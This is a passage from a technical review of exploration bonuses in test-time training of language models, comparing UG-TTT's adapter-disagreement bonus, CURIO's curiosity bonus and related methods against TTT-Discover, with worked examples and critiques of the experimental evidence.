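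The archive gives B some protection, because PUCT can choose an archived solution that uses B as a starting point, and its descendants are then compared only with each other. But TTT-Discover stores only the two best solutions from each starting point. In the example, about 13 of the 64 rollouts use A and score 0.70, so A fills both places and B never enters the archive. All eight groups also train the same adapter, so what the model learns from one line of solutions can change what it writes in the others.

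### Many short runs or one long run

When a run tends to settle on one approach, an obvious alternative to continuing it is to start several runs. Thomas and colleagues, whose drug design study Riaz and colleagues cite for their general claim, compared the two. Each of the four tasks in their benchmark, MolExp, has two to four known drug candidates with similar biological effects but dissimilar structures, and the goal is to find all of them. The reward for a molecule is its similarity to the nearest candidate. The score for a task is the product of the best similarities achieved for each candidate, so a run that finds one of three exactly and reaches a similarity of only 0.4 to each of the others scores 1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

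A single agent, meaning one trained copy of the model, generated 10,000 molecules and scored about 1.6 out of a possible 4 over the four tasks. With 128 agents, each trained independently on its own 10,000 molecules, the combined score was about 3.5. This score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents. A single agent with a larger budget stopped improving at 40,000 molecules, and the variety of its molecules fell.

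Exploration bonuses barely changed this. The best-performing bonus in earlier molecular work, which rewards molecules unlike those the model has already seen, slightly raised the score and the variety. It made the agent's similarity to one candidate fluctuate but did not lead the agent to another. Giving repeated molecules a reward of zero didn't help either. Thomas and colleagues also tried eleven ways of linking four agents, such as sharing memories or rewarding them for behaving differently, and none did significantly better than four independent agents. Several increased variety, but more variety usually went with a lower score.

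The reward partly explains why, because an agent that has found one candidate already has the maximum reward and gains nothing by finding a second. Independent agents can still find different candidates by chance. If one run in twenty ends at a particular candidate, 32 runs will all miss it 19% of the time, and 128 runs 0.1% of the time. The study shows narrowing under a reward that arrives only at the end, but it is weak evidence that rare rewards caused the narrowing, because partly similar molecules received partial credit.

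Its results only partly carry over to general language models. The agents were recurrent networks with three layers of 512 units, or roughly four million weights. They wrote short strings of chemical symbols with no reasoning. Thomas and colleagues expect the same behaviour from any starting model, but they did not test one that writes ordinary text. Cost is also an obstacle, since 128 runs of TTT-Discover would come to about $64,000.

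Separate runs help only if they reach different solutions. On the antipsychotic drug task, all 128 agents chose the same candidate. A large language model may be just as strongly biased toward certain solutions before training begins. In Si and colleagues' language-model task, two ideas already made up 40% of the proposals, and restarting from the same weights might well lead back to them.

### Narrowing without any change to the weights

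Search can also lose variety when the model's weights stay fixed. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, studied programs that repeatedly show a frozen model some of its earlier solutions and ask for a better one. They built 12 simple versions and ran them on five tasks, including job scheduling, circle packing and prompt writing. New solutions became more alike as a search went on. Solutions were generally more varied when the model answered the same prompt many times. Sakarvadia and colleagues suspect that the earlier solutions in the prompt steer the model towards similar ones.

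Riaz and colleagues attribute narrowing to training one model with a single score, but that cannot explain why searches with a frozen model also narrow. TTT-Discover puts earlier solutions in the prompt and also updates the weights, and either could reduce the variety of its solutions. Comparing that variety with and without training would separate the two effects, but the published ablation results include only rewards.

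Sakarvadia and colleagues found that rejecting new solutions that were too similar to stored ones generally increased variety but rarely improved the best scores. They tried several similarity thresholds and sometimes used a second model as judge. On circle packing, the average best score was 2.44 without this filtering and between 2.04 and 2.34 with it. On a task about moving data between cloud providers, the most successful searches were slightly more varied at the start, but they also narrowed later. Narrowing may be right if a search has already found a good approach, but narrowing around a poor one prevents it from finding better solutions.

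The quality of the first 15 solutions predicted the final result, so Sakarvadia and colleagues spent part of the budget on independent samples and started the search from the best of them, removing only near-duplicates. With the same total budget, this beat both pure sampling and pure step-by-step search, and a similar start improved three existing search programs by 2% to 21%. Stricter filtering for variety lowered the quality of the starting set and led to worse final solutions.

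## Disagreement between adapters as an exploration bonus

Riaz and colleagues try to keep a search varied by rewarding attempts that expose gaps in what the model has learned. Their system, UG-TTT (uncertainty-guided test-time training), keeps TTT-Discover's archive and entropic objective but replaces its single LoRA adapter with five, all attached to the same frozen model. Every adapter predicts the tokens of each attempt, and the attempt gets a bonus when the adapters' next-token predictions differ.

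### Missing knowledge and arbitrary choices

A model can be unsure of the next token for two reasons. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the outcome, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and shrinks with more data. A programmer can call a loop counter `i` or `j`, and no amount of training will make one of them the correct choice. But if a model is unsure whether an optimiser works well on a given problem, it could find out by trying it. A single model's entropy can be high in both cases, so an entropy bonus would also reward arbitrary choices.

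Comparing several versions of the model can separate the two. If adapter $k$ of $K$ predicts the next token with distribution $p_k$, and $\bar p$ is the average of these distributions, the mutual information between the token and the choice of adapter is

$$\mathrm{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

where $H$ is entropy. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes this quantity as the reduction in uncertainty about the outcome that comes from knowing the model's parameters. With two adapters and two possible tokens, it works out as follows, in bits:

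| Adapter 1 | Adapter 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The average prediction is 50/50 in both of the top rows, but only adapters that contradict each other produce any mutual information.

The formula strictly measures conflict, which is why Wimmer and colleagues criticise its use as a measure of ignorance. A learner that considers every probability of an event from 0 to 1 equally plausible has a mutual information of 0.28 bits. A learner that gives equal weight to 0 and 1 and excludes everything between has ruled out more possibilities, yet its mutual information is 1 bit. The formula also misses gaps that all the adapters share. If the frozen model rarely produces some method, all five adapters will probably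 omit it, and the formula will show no disagreement about the omission.

### From tokens to one number per attempt

UG-TTT generates attempts in groups of eight, each group building on one solution from the archive. The adapters take turns writing, so three of them write two attempts each and the other two write one each. All five then make predictions at every token of all eight attempts, which gives a mutual information value for each token. Keeping five full copies of a language model in memory would be impractical. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, proposed using LoRA adapters instead.

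Much of a program consists of brackets, indentation and keywords, on which the adapters agree, so the mutual information averaged over all tokens would be close to zero. Riaz and colleagues therefore average only the 7% of tokens with the highest mutual information, a cutoff they describe as a heuristic.

The result is a single number for the attempt, $U_i$, and every token in the attempt receives the same bonus. UG-TTT therefore computes its signal at every token but applies it in the same form as an outcome reward. In a case study, Riaz and colleagues write that the bonus goes to the tokens where a program imports a library routine instead of starting a hand-written loop. But their update gives those tokens the same bonus as the rest of the attempt, so even if UG-TTT works, it can't show that adaptation needs a dense signal.

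### How large the bonus is

UG-TTT first standardises the disagreement within each group, so that $\tilde U_i$ is the number of standard deviations by which attempt $i$ lies above or below the group's average. It then changes the advantage to

$$A_i^{\text{shaped}} = A_i + \gamma\,\overline{|A|}\,\tilde U_i, \qquad \gamma = 0.1\times\min\!\left(\frac{\beta}{2},\,10\right)$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage from TTT-Discover's exponential weights, $\overline{|A|}$ is the average absolute advantage in the group, and $\beta$ is the value TTT-Discover calculates for the group. The strength $\gamma$ reaches its maximum of 1 when $\beta$ is 20.

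For example, seven attempts at packing circles might score 2.60 and one might score 2.62. Then $\beta$ is about 123, so the bonus has full strength. Before the bonus, the best attempt has an advantage of +10.8, the others have −0.61, and the average absolute advantage is 1.88. If one of the ordinary attempts has a disagreement one standard deviation above average, its advantage becomes −0.61 + 1.88 = +1.27. Training then makes that attempt more likely, although it scored no better than the other six. The best attempt's advantage stays above +6 whatever its disagreement. A program that doesn't run can also earn the bonus. Its advantage from the task can't be lower than −1, so in such a group, a disagreement about half a standard deviation above average would be enough to reinforce it.

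Riaz and colleagues tie the bonus's strength to $\beta$ because they want more exploration as the policy narrows. But $\beta$ depends only on the rewards, so eight different algorithms with nearly equal scores produce as large a $\beta$ as eight near-copies of one algorithm. If one program outscores seven tied programs, the bonus reaches full strength whenever the lead is smaller than about 0.12, a large margin on these problems. If only three of the eight programs run and all three score 2.60, $\beta$ is about 1.2 and the strength is 0.06. In practice, the bonus is probably weak while many programs fail and at its maximum once most of them work.

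When all rewards in a group are equal, $\overline{|A|}$ is zero, so the bonus disappears however strongly the adapters disagree, and UG-TTT drops the group. UG-TTT can therefore counteract narrowing, but it can't help a model that hasn't yet written a valid solution. When rewards are nearly equal, the adaptive $\beta$ keeps the advantages large, as it does in TTT-Discover, so the bonus doesn't shrink as Riaz and colleagues say it does.

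### Keeping the adapters different

New adapters have no effect, so all five make the same predictions and the bonus is zero. They then train on the same attempts with the same advantages, so they learn much the same thing. In pilot runs, Riaz and colleagues found that within two or three rounds the adapters were responding to the same directions in their input and the disagreement had nearly disappeared.

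They remedy this by adding a term to the training loss. At each layer, they stack the five matrices that receive the layer's input into one tall matrix and compute its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Training pushes this sum up. For example, if two adapters have one row each, the nuclear norm is 1.41 when both rows are (1, 0) and 2 when the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Riaz and colleagues prove that when the matrices have a fixed size, the sum is largest when the adapters respond to mutually perpendicular directions.

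The condition about size matters because two identical rows of (2, 0) have a nuclear norm of 2.83, which is higher than that of the perpendicular pair. Riaz and colleagues do not correct the norm for size, so training can also raise it by making the matrices larger. They argue that the optimiser keeps the adapters roughly equal in size, but the adapters can still all grow together.

A bigger question is whether the disagreement reflects missing knowledge. According to *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024), ensemble members usually differ because they start from different weights or see different batches of data. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026), for instance, trains five adapters from different random seeds. Such members tend to agree where the data settle a question and differ where they don't, so their spread can indicate missing knowledge. UG-TTT pushes its adapters apart regardless of how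 much the model has learned, so some of their disagreement may come from the regulariser itself. One could test this by checking whether disagreement decreases for methods the model has practised a lot. Riaz and colleagues don't report such a test.

### The best rewards after 384 attempts

Riaz and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on four of TTT-Discover's mathematics problems, with one run per problem for each method. A run had six rounds of 64 attempts, or 384 in total, and took about 32 hours on one graphics processor. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had used 25,600 attempts with the same model, about 67 times as many. The best results, with rewards converted to bounds where necessary, were:

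| Problem | Baseline, 384 attempts | UG-TTT, 384 attempts | TTT-Discover, 25,600 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.567 | 1.561 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8532 | 0.8563 | 0.9472 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher) | 2.6302 | 2.6359 | 2.6360 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem (lower) | 0.38206 | 0.38216 | 0.38093 |

UG-TTT raised the best reward by about 0.4% on each autocorrelation problem and by 0.2% on circle packing, but on Erdős' problem its best reward was 0.03% lower than the baseline's. The autocorrelation gains are small next to what a longer run achieves, closing about a tenth of the gap to the full TTT-Discover result on the first inequality and a thirtieth on the second. The full results seem repeatable, since Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CURIO*, got averages of 1.505 and 0.946 over three runs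 with the same model and budget.

UG-TTT's most impressive result is in circle packing, where it almost matched the full TTT-Discover run. Riaz and colleagues compare UG-TTT's 384 attempts with the full run's 25,600, but 25,600 is that run's whole budget, and the run may have found its best packing much earlier.

They also report that UG-TTT passed a reward of 0.63 on the first inequality at step 12, while the baseline needed 189 steps. These steps must be individual attempts, since a run has only six updates. The first 64 attempts come before any update, when UG-TTT's adapters still predict what the original model predicts, so its early lead was luck.

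The result on the second inequality depends on a setting that Riaz and colleagues chose after comparing outcomes. By default, UG-TTT stops an attempt's reasoning early if the adapters disagree little after about 4,000 tokens. With early stopping on, the best reward was 0.8415, below the baseline. They switched it off for this problem and for Erdős' problem, where it also lowered the best reward, and reported the better numbers. With the default settings throughout, UG-TTT would have beaten the baseline on two problems and lost on two. On the second inequality, the runs with and without early stopping continued from the same checkpoint, but their best rewards differ by 0.0148, nearly five times the reported gain over the baseline. Early stopping may explain the whole difference, but one run of each is not enough to rule out chance.

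### Fewer families of solutions

The effect on variety was much larger. Riaz and colleagues sorted the valid solutions into families, such as different kinds of search algorithm or different starting arrangements of circles. They measured the entropy of the families in the last round:

| Problem | Baseline (bits) | UG-TTT (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | 0.70 | 1.71 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.50 | 1.12 |
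| Packing 26 circles | 0.70 | 1.23 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem | 0.67 | 1.62 |

The averages of 0.65 and 1.42 bits correspond to about 1.6 and 2.7 equally common families. By the end of the baseline runs, a single family made up 82% to 93% of valid solutions, while at least three families remained under UG-TTT. This is the most direct measurement of narrowing in TTT-Discover, and it suggests that neither the archive nor the entropic objective prevents this narrowing.

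The baseline narrowed fast. The model that produced the last round's attempts had been updated only five times. The archived solutions in its prompts may have contributed, as they can in searches with a frozen model. But UG-TTT used the same kind of archive and its attempts stayed more varied, so the archive probably isn't the whole explanation.

The families are approximate. Riaz and colleagues assign each solution to the first matching entry in a list of regular expressions (text-search patterns), so programs that work in similar ways can end up in different families. On the second inequality, the baseline's best program was a hand-written genetic algorithm, and UG-TTT's best program called a library routine for differential evolution. Riaz and colleagues describe the hand-written program as reimplementing the components of differential evolution, yet they treat the library version as a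 family that the baseline failed to explore. The patterns can also miss real differences between programs that share keywords.

Other measures of variety can give different results. Feng and colleagues measured how much TTT-Discover's programs differed in length, number of lines and characters used over runs of 50 rounds. On Erdős' problem, their measure fell from 290 in the early rounds to 206, then rose to 331. But text can stay varied while the number of distinct ideas falls. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counted the distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions to mathematics problems. After training that rewarded differences in wording, the average number of approaches fell from 2.30 to 1.52, compared with 1.79 after plain GRPO. A list of algorithm names probably reflects the variety of ideas better than text length does, but nobody has checked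 the UG-TTT families against human judgement.

More variety didn't reliably improve the best solution. Entropy rose by 0.94 bits on Erdős' problem, where the best reward fell, and by only 0.53 bits on circle packing, where UG-TTT came closest to the full TTT-Discover result. As evidence that the surviving families were useful, Riaz and colleagues take the method behind a winning solution on each problem and count how often it appears among each run's 30 best attempts. The counts for UG-TTT and the baseline are 18 and 1, 13 and 0, 13 and 1, and 6 and 0. This comparison is biased towards UG-TTT because the methods come from its own best attempts. On Erdős' problem, the baseline reached a higher best reward without using the chosen method in any of its 30 best attempts.

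### Removing the regulariser

Riaz and colleagues tested one component, the nuclear-norm regulariser, on circle packing. Without it, the average disagreement in the last round was 0.0000066 instead of 0.022, and the best reward was 2.6302 instead of 2.6359. They conclude that the regulariser is essential, and the more than three-thousandfold difference in disagreement supports this for the disagreement signal.

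But removing the regulariser removes both the differences between the adapters and the bonus for disagreement. Five adapters that behave differently will write more varied programs just by taking turns, even if disagreement isn't rewarded. Keeping the regulariser and setting the bonus to zero would separate these effects. Without that run, the extra variety can't be credited to the bonus. It is also unclear how much new evidence the test adds, because its score of 2.6302 on circle packing is identical to the baseline's. Riaz and colleagues describe that baseline as having one adapter in some places and five in others, so the two results may come from the same run.

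*POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) suggests that a similar ensemble may not need a bonus. It trains up to 16 adapters on a model's output layer, along with the shared weights. Each adapter gives every attempt a random whole-number weight with an average of 1, so it ignores about 37% of the attempts and counts some of the others more than once. The adapters differ because each learns from a different sample of the attempts. A randomly chosen adapter writes each new attempt, and there is no bonus for disagreement. Using 16 adapters increased the running time by 7.7%.

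Menet and colleagues also checked whether disagreement reflects missing knowledge. A policy trained with a KL penalty implicitly estimates each attempt's reward, and one can calculate this estimate from how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. On molecule design, the variance between the adapters' estimates correlated almost perfectly with their squared error. In a search for stable proteins, the adapters' predictions diverged early and converged once the search found the best solution, as one would expect if they differed because of what they had yet to learn.

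Across 25 random seeds, POETS needed fewer attempts than GRPO to find good solutions in several scientific design tasks, and the proteins it generated stayed more varied. With a pass/fail reward on AIME questions, it was also more robust when training repeated the same questions. These experiments compare POETS with GRPO and other search methods on different problems, so they don't show how it would perform against UG-TTT.

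## Prediction error as a curiosity bonus

UG-TTT compares five adapters to find gaps in a model's knowledge. An older method needs only one network, which learns to predict the result of each action. The learner gets a bonus, which researchers call curiosity, whenever the prediction is wrong. Errors tend to be large in unfamiliar situations and to shrink with practice, so the bonus draws the learner towards what it hasn't tried and then fades.

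### Curiosity and the noisy television

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, trace the idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 1991. Much later work builds on the version by Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*. For an action $a_t$ in a situation $s_t$, their bonus is

$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\lVert f(\phi(s_t),a_t)-\phi(s_{t+1})\big\rVert^2$$

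Here $\phi$ is a network that turns a situation into a list of features, $f$ predicts the features of the next situation, and $\eta$ sets the size of the bonus.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested curiosity in a simulated maze of nine rooms with a single reward at the goal. An agent trained on that reward alone never found the goal in any trial. With a curiosity bonus, the agent learned in most trials to reach the goal every time. They then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Because the agent can't predict the next channel, it can keep earning a bonus indefinitely by changing channels. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal.

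This weakness, the "noisy TV" problem, can arise without true randomness. Burda and colleagues point out that a predictor also makes persistent errors when it is too weak or lacks some of the information it needs, and these errors produce the same undeserved bonus.

Several methods partly remedy the attraction to noise. Pathak and colleagues train the features $\phi$ to contain the information needed to infer the agent's action, so $\phi$ can omit leaves moving in the wind, but not a television that the agent controls. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) replace the next situation as the prediction target with the output of a frozen network with random weights, which involves no chance. A second network learns to copy that output, and its error is large on inputs unlike those it has trained on. Bhaskara and Wang estimate the error that would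 remain after unlimited training and subtract it from the bonus. According to *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewarding learning progress, meaning improvement in the predictions, also avoids the attraction to noise.

### Two forerunners in ordinary training

Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Navigate the Unknown*, applied the random-network method to language models. They first called the system i-MENTOR and later IMAGINE. Scoring every partial response made training worse, because short beginnings dominated the predictor's data. Five responses of 253 to 701 tokens contain 2,434 partial responses. The researchers therefore compute one error per complete response. The reward, which they call dense, is dense only in the weaker sense that failed rollouts receive it too.

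i-MENTOR gives the bonus only to wrong answers and adds it after computing the advantages. If every answer in a group is wrong, the group therefore still produces an update, which favours the least familiar answers most.

On Countdown-4, a puzzle about combining four numbers to reach a target, the bonus raised GRPO's average accuracy over five runs from 38.7% to 47.4%, with a reported spread of about five points. On easier school mathematics, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 82.5%. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, the bonus raised the number solved from 9 to 11 with one attempt per question, and from 10 to 12 with 32 attempts. The 31 extra attempts added only one solved question with or without the bonus, so the results give little sign that the model's answers became more varied.

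*CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration; Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed two other measures. The first is the trajectory-entropy reward with its sign reversed, so it rewards surprising responses instead of predictable ones. It is capped at a fraction of the outcome reward. The second uses a critic, a network that estimates the final reward from a partial response. The critic has several output heads, each trained on a different sample of the data, and the bonus is the standard deviation of their estimates.

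With Qwen3-4B-Base, the surprise bonus raised GRPO's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 48.2% to 50.6%, and pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 41.9% to 48.5%. When Dai and colleagues kept the bonus at full strength throughout training, the average was 48.2%, the same as without it. A critic with 16 heads raised PPO's average from 46.5% to 48.6%. The heads disagreed less as training went on, and less on training problems than on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that their disagreement reflects a lack of experience.

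### How CURIO calculates its bonus

Feng and colleagues' system, CURIO, uses a curiosity bonus when training on a single open problem. It keeps TTT-Discover's archive and exponential weights and adds the bonus to individual tokens.

At each position in a text, the last layer of a language model produces a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers from which the model calculates the probabilities of the next token. CURIO treats the hidden state before a token as the situation, the token as the action, and the hidden state after it as the result. An encoder $\phi$ and a predictor $f$, each a network of three layers, then give the error

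$$e_t = \tfrac12\,\big\lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - f(\phi(s_t),a_t)\big\rVert$$

Each epoch, a round of up to 512 attempts, begins with the model writing programs and the evaluator scoring them. CURIO then goes through the attempts eight at a time, records the prediction errors, and only afterwards trains the encoder and predictor on those attempts. It subtracts the epoch's average error from each error and divides by the standard deviation. If a token was the model's most likely choice, its bonus is set to zero. Every other token keeps its standardised error as a bonus $b_t$, and its advantage becomes

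$$\tilde A_t = A_t + \eta\, b_t$$

The weight $\eta$ starts at 0.3 or 0.5, depending on the problem. It falls to half its starting value by the middle of the run and stays at a tenth of that value from about epoch 40 of 50.

Suppose the average error is 4, the standard deviation is 1 and $\eta$ is 0.5:

| Was the token the model's first choice? | Prediction error | Addition to the advantage |
|---|---|---|
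| Yes | 6 | 0 |
| No | 6 | +1.0 |
| No | 3 | −0.5 |

In a group of 64 where one program scores highest and the other 63 tie, each tied program has an advantage of about −0.3. The middle token, with an advantage of +0.7, therefore becomes more likely even if it came from a tied program. The bonus hardly matters in the leading program, whose advantage is about +28. The bottom row shows that CURIO can also discourage a departure from the model's first choice when the result was easy to predict.

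In CURIO, a token earns a bonus only for the hidden state that immediately follows it. In most earlier work on curiosity, an action also gets credit for surprises it leads to later. A CURIO token that begins a new line of reasoning gets no credit for a surprise that the reasoning produces a hundred tokens later.

This bonus differs from token to token, unlike the one in UG-TTT, so it is both dense and intrinsic in the strict sense. Setting $\eta$ to zero turns CURIO back into TTT-Discover. Testing Riaz and colleagues' claim requires an experiment that changes only a dense intrinsic signal, and comparing CURIO with TTT-Discover comes close to that.

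### The comparison with TTT-Discover

Feng and colleagues ran both methods with Qwen3 models of 8, 14 and 235 billion parameters and a budget of 25,600 attempts per run. Each cell gives the result for TTT-Discover and then for CURIO, averaged over three runs:

| Problem | 8B | 14B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380995 → 0.380932 | 0.380979 → 0.380919 | 0.380918 → 0.380880 |
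| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50546 → 1.50513 | 1.50608 → 1.50591 | 1.50376 → 1.50315 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9463 → 0.9481 | 0.9391 → 0.9418 | 0.9562 → 0.9588 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.4935 → 1.4846 | 1.4592 → 1.4578 | 1.4561 → 1.4549 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher) | 2.63598, both | 2.63598, both | 2.63598, both |
| Hadamard matrix (higher) | 0.5809 → 0.6048 | 0.5864 → 0.6061 | 0.7846 → 0.9284 |
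| Cell denoising, PBMC data (higher) | 0.6842 → 0.7009 | 0.6901 → 0.7052 | 0.7011 → 0.7156 |
| Cell denoising, Tabula data (higher) | 0.6468 → 0.7165 | 0.7012 → 0.7218 | 0.7254 → 0.7408 |

CURIO did better on every problem except circle packing, where both methods matched the best known value. On the Hadamard problem, it improved the score by 18% with the largest model and by 4.1% and 3.4% with the smaller ones. Its gains on the other mathematics problems were at most 0.6%.

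Those percentages are small partly because all the results are close to the records. On Erdős' problem at 8B, CURIO closed about half of the gap between its control and TTT-Discover's published record of 0.380876. But Yuksekgonul and colleagues had already reached 0.380932, CURIO's average, with the same 8B model and no curiosity bonus, so differences between runs or implementations can be as large as this gain. CURIO's averages with the 235B model also fall slightly short of their main results with gpt-oss-120b on the three comparable problems (Erdős' and the first two autocorrelation inequalities). That comparison is a little unfair to CURIO, since it sets averages against best results and the models differ.

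In the denoising task, the model writes a program that removes measurement noise from counts of molecules in single cells. Training uses one data set, and the scores in the table come from two others. The largest gain, 10.8% on the Tabula data at 8B, is due in large part to a weak control. The search starts from a program that already scores 0.6414 on these data, and TTT-Discover, the control, only raised that to 0.6468. The system from *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which also trains the model during the search, beat CURIO on the same data, with a score of 0.7207 against 0.7165 and a lower squared error.

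### The jump on the Hadamard problem

The task is to fill a 29 × 29 matrix with 1s and −1s so that its determinant is as large as possible. The score is the determinant divided by $2^{28}\times 7^{12}\times 342$, a scale that *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) also uses for searches with a frozen model. *Maximal determinants and saturated D-optimal designs of orders 19 and 37* (2011) shows that the determinant must be below $2^{28}\times 7^{12}\times 329$, so every score is below 0.962.

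The best known matrix, from *New lower bounds for the maximal determinant problem*, has a factor of 320 and so scores 0.936. It dates from 2003, and *Combinatorics of Complex Maximal Determinant Matrices* (2024) still lists it as the record. CURIO's average of 0.928 is a big improvement over the control and within 1% of the record, but it isn't a new discovery.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Feng and colleagues publish only averages, and they warn that differences between averages don't establish statistical significance. If one control run had reached 0.93 and the other two had stopped at 0.71, the control's average would be 0.78. The gap would then be due to two runs that got stuck. The advantage doesn't grow steadily with model size either, since it was slightly smaller at 14B than at 8B.

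### Choosing the weight on the test problems

Feng and colleagues tried starting weights of 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 for the curiosity bonus with the 14B model. A weight of 0.3 worked best on the autocorrelation inequalities, and 0.5 worked best on Erdős' problem, the Hadamard problem and denoising. At 0.8, CURIO did worse than the control on some problems.

They then used the best weight for each problem in the main comparison, except for circle packing, which was not in the sweep and kept the default of 0.3. This gives CURIO an advantage at 14B, where it had three chances to beat a control that had one. If the bonus did nothing, the best of the three weights would still beat the control 75% of the time on each problem, and 18% of the time on all six. For denoising, the sweep also used results on the two data sets that were meant to be held out, although the final program within each run was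 chosen without them.

The sweep is a less likely explanation for the results at 8B and 235B, because the weights used there came from the 14B runs. CURIO won on all six problems at both sizes. If each comparison were a coin toss, the chance of winning all twelve would be 1 in 4,096, so the benefit is probably real, though usually small.

### Prediction error and novelty

CURIO's prediction error can be large even when the text contains no new idea. This version of the noisy television comes from missing information rather than chance, since the whole text fully determines the hidden state after each token. The predictor gets only one hidden state and one token, while the language model can attend to everything it has written. If a program uses a variable that it defined 5,000 tokens earlier, the resulting hidden state may depend on details that the predictor never receives, and more training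 wouldn't remove that error. CURIO subtracts the average error of the whole epoch, so a token that is always hard to predict can earn a bonus in every epoch. Bhaskara and Wang instead subtract a separate estimate for each kind of transition.

Training the language model also changes its hidden states, so prediction errors can rise even on familiar text. CURIO trains its encoder only to make prediction easy, without the extra task that Pathak and colleagues used. An encoder that gave the same output for every input would make prediction perfect and the features useless, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not rule this out. A partial collapse might not be visible in the size of the bonus, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the small differences that remain.

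The gains may also have a simpler explanation. Tokens the model considered unlikely may tend to lead to hidden states that are harder to predict. If so, the bonus would be positive on average and would mainly reward departing from the model's first choice, much like the surprise bonus of Dai and colleagues. Giving the same tokens a constant bonus, or a random one of similar size, would test this. The published ablations instead compare types of predictor and sources of hidden states. Features from the model being trained worked best on most problems, but frozen features from its original version or from another language model sometimes did better.

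### Measuring the variety of programs

As evidence that CURIO explores more, Feng and colleagues compare the code it generates with TTT-Discover's. They take the measure from OpenEvolve, an open-source program for evolving code. For two programs it is

$$d = 0.1\,|\Delta L| + 10\,|\Delta N| + 0.5\,|\Delta S|$$

where $\Delta L$ is the difference in length in characters, $\Delta N$ is the difference in the number of line breaks, and $|\Delta S|$ is the number of distinct characters that appear in only one of the programs. OpenEvolve's routine averages at most six pairs, drawn from up to five programs.

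| Epochs | Erdős, TTT-Discover | Erdős, CURIO | Circles, TTT-Discover | Circles, CURIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | 290 | 329 | 294 | 326 |
| 13–25 | 323 | 402 | 225 | 280 |
| 26–38 | 206 | 285 | 158 | 219 |
| 39–49 | 331 | 411 | 250 | 304 |

CURIO's programs score 11% to 39% higher throughout. But adding 20 comment lines of 40 characters each to a program makes a copy that differs from the original by about 280, as much as many of the averages in the table. Six extra lines of ordinary length are enough to produce the largest gap between the two methods. Two unrelated algorithms score zero if they have the same length, number of lines and set of characters. Feng and colleagues accept that the measure doesn't capture differences in meaning. The measure is much weaker evidence of variety than the solution-family counts for UG-TTT, which were themselves rough, and it can't show whether CURIO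 kept any method that TTT-Discover lost.

### Groups with equal rewards

Before calculating the bonus, CURIO discards every group whose attempts all have the same reward, and it doesn't train the predictor on those groups either. If all 64 programs in a group fail, the model learns nothing from them, however surprising they were, whereas a model trained with i-MENTOR can learn from a group of wrong answers.

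In the denoising task, a program gets no reward unless it passes a strict statistical test. Feng and colleagues report that without guidance almost every early attempt fails this test, which leaves the run with no gradient. They solved the problem by adding advice to the prompt, including the order in which to remove noise and normalise the data.

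## Bonuses for rare answers and reasoning when labels are missing

CURIO weighs its curiosity bonus against an evaluator's score, so a surprising but bad program usually still loses. Majority-vote training has no such check, and correct answers that lose the vote tend to disappear. Several methods add exploration to prevent this, but a rare answer may be correct or mistaken, and rarity alone can't distinguish the two.

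In the earlier example of eight responses, the wrong answer 40 wins with three votes, the correct answer 25 gets two, and the mistakes 13, 52 and 60 get one each. A bonus for rarity would help 25, but it would help the three single-vote mistakes more.

### Rare answers that the model writes confidently

Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, use the model's confidence to choose among rare answers. In their method, DARE, every answer earns some reward. If answer $y$ appears $n(y)$ times among $M$ responses, and $u(y)$ is the average token entropy of those responses, then its share of the reward and its bonus are

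$$\hat p(y)=\frac{n(y)/u(y)}{\sum_{y'} n(y')/u(y')},\qquad b(y)=\Big(1-\frac{n(y)}{M}\Big)\big(1-u(y)\big)$$

The reward is $\hat p(y)+\alpha\,b(y)$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and some plausible entropies, the eight responses get these values:

| Answer | Responses | Entropy | Share | Bonus | Reward | Advantage | Advantage from the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
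| 40 (wrong) | 3 | 0.4 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.563 | +0.69 | +1.29 |
| 25 (correct) | 2 | 0.4 | 0.250 | 0.450 | 0.475 | +0.19 | −0.77 |
| 13 (wrong) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.250 | 0.700 | 0.600 | +0.91 | −0.77 |
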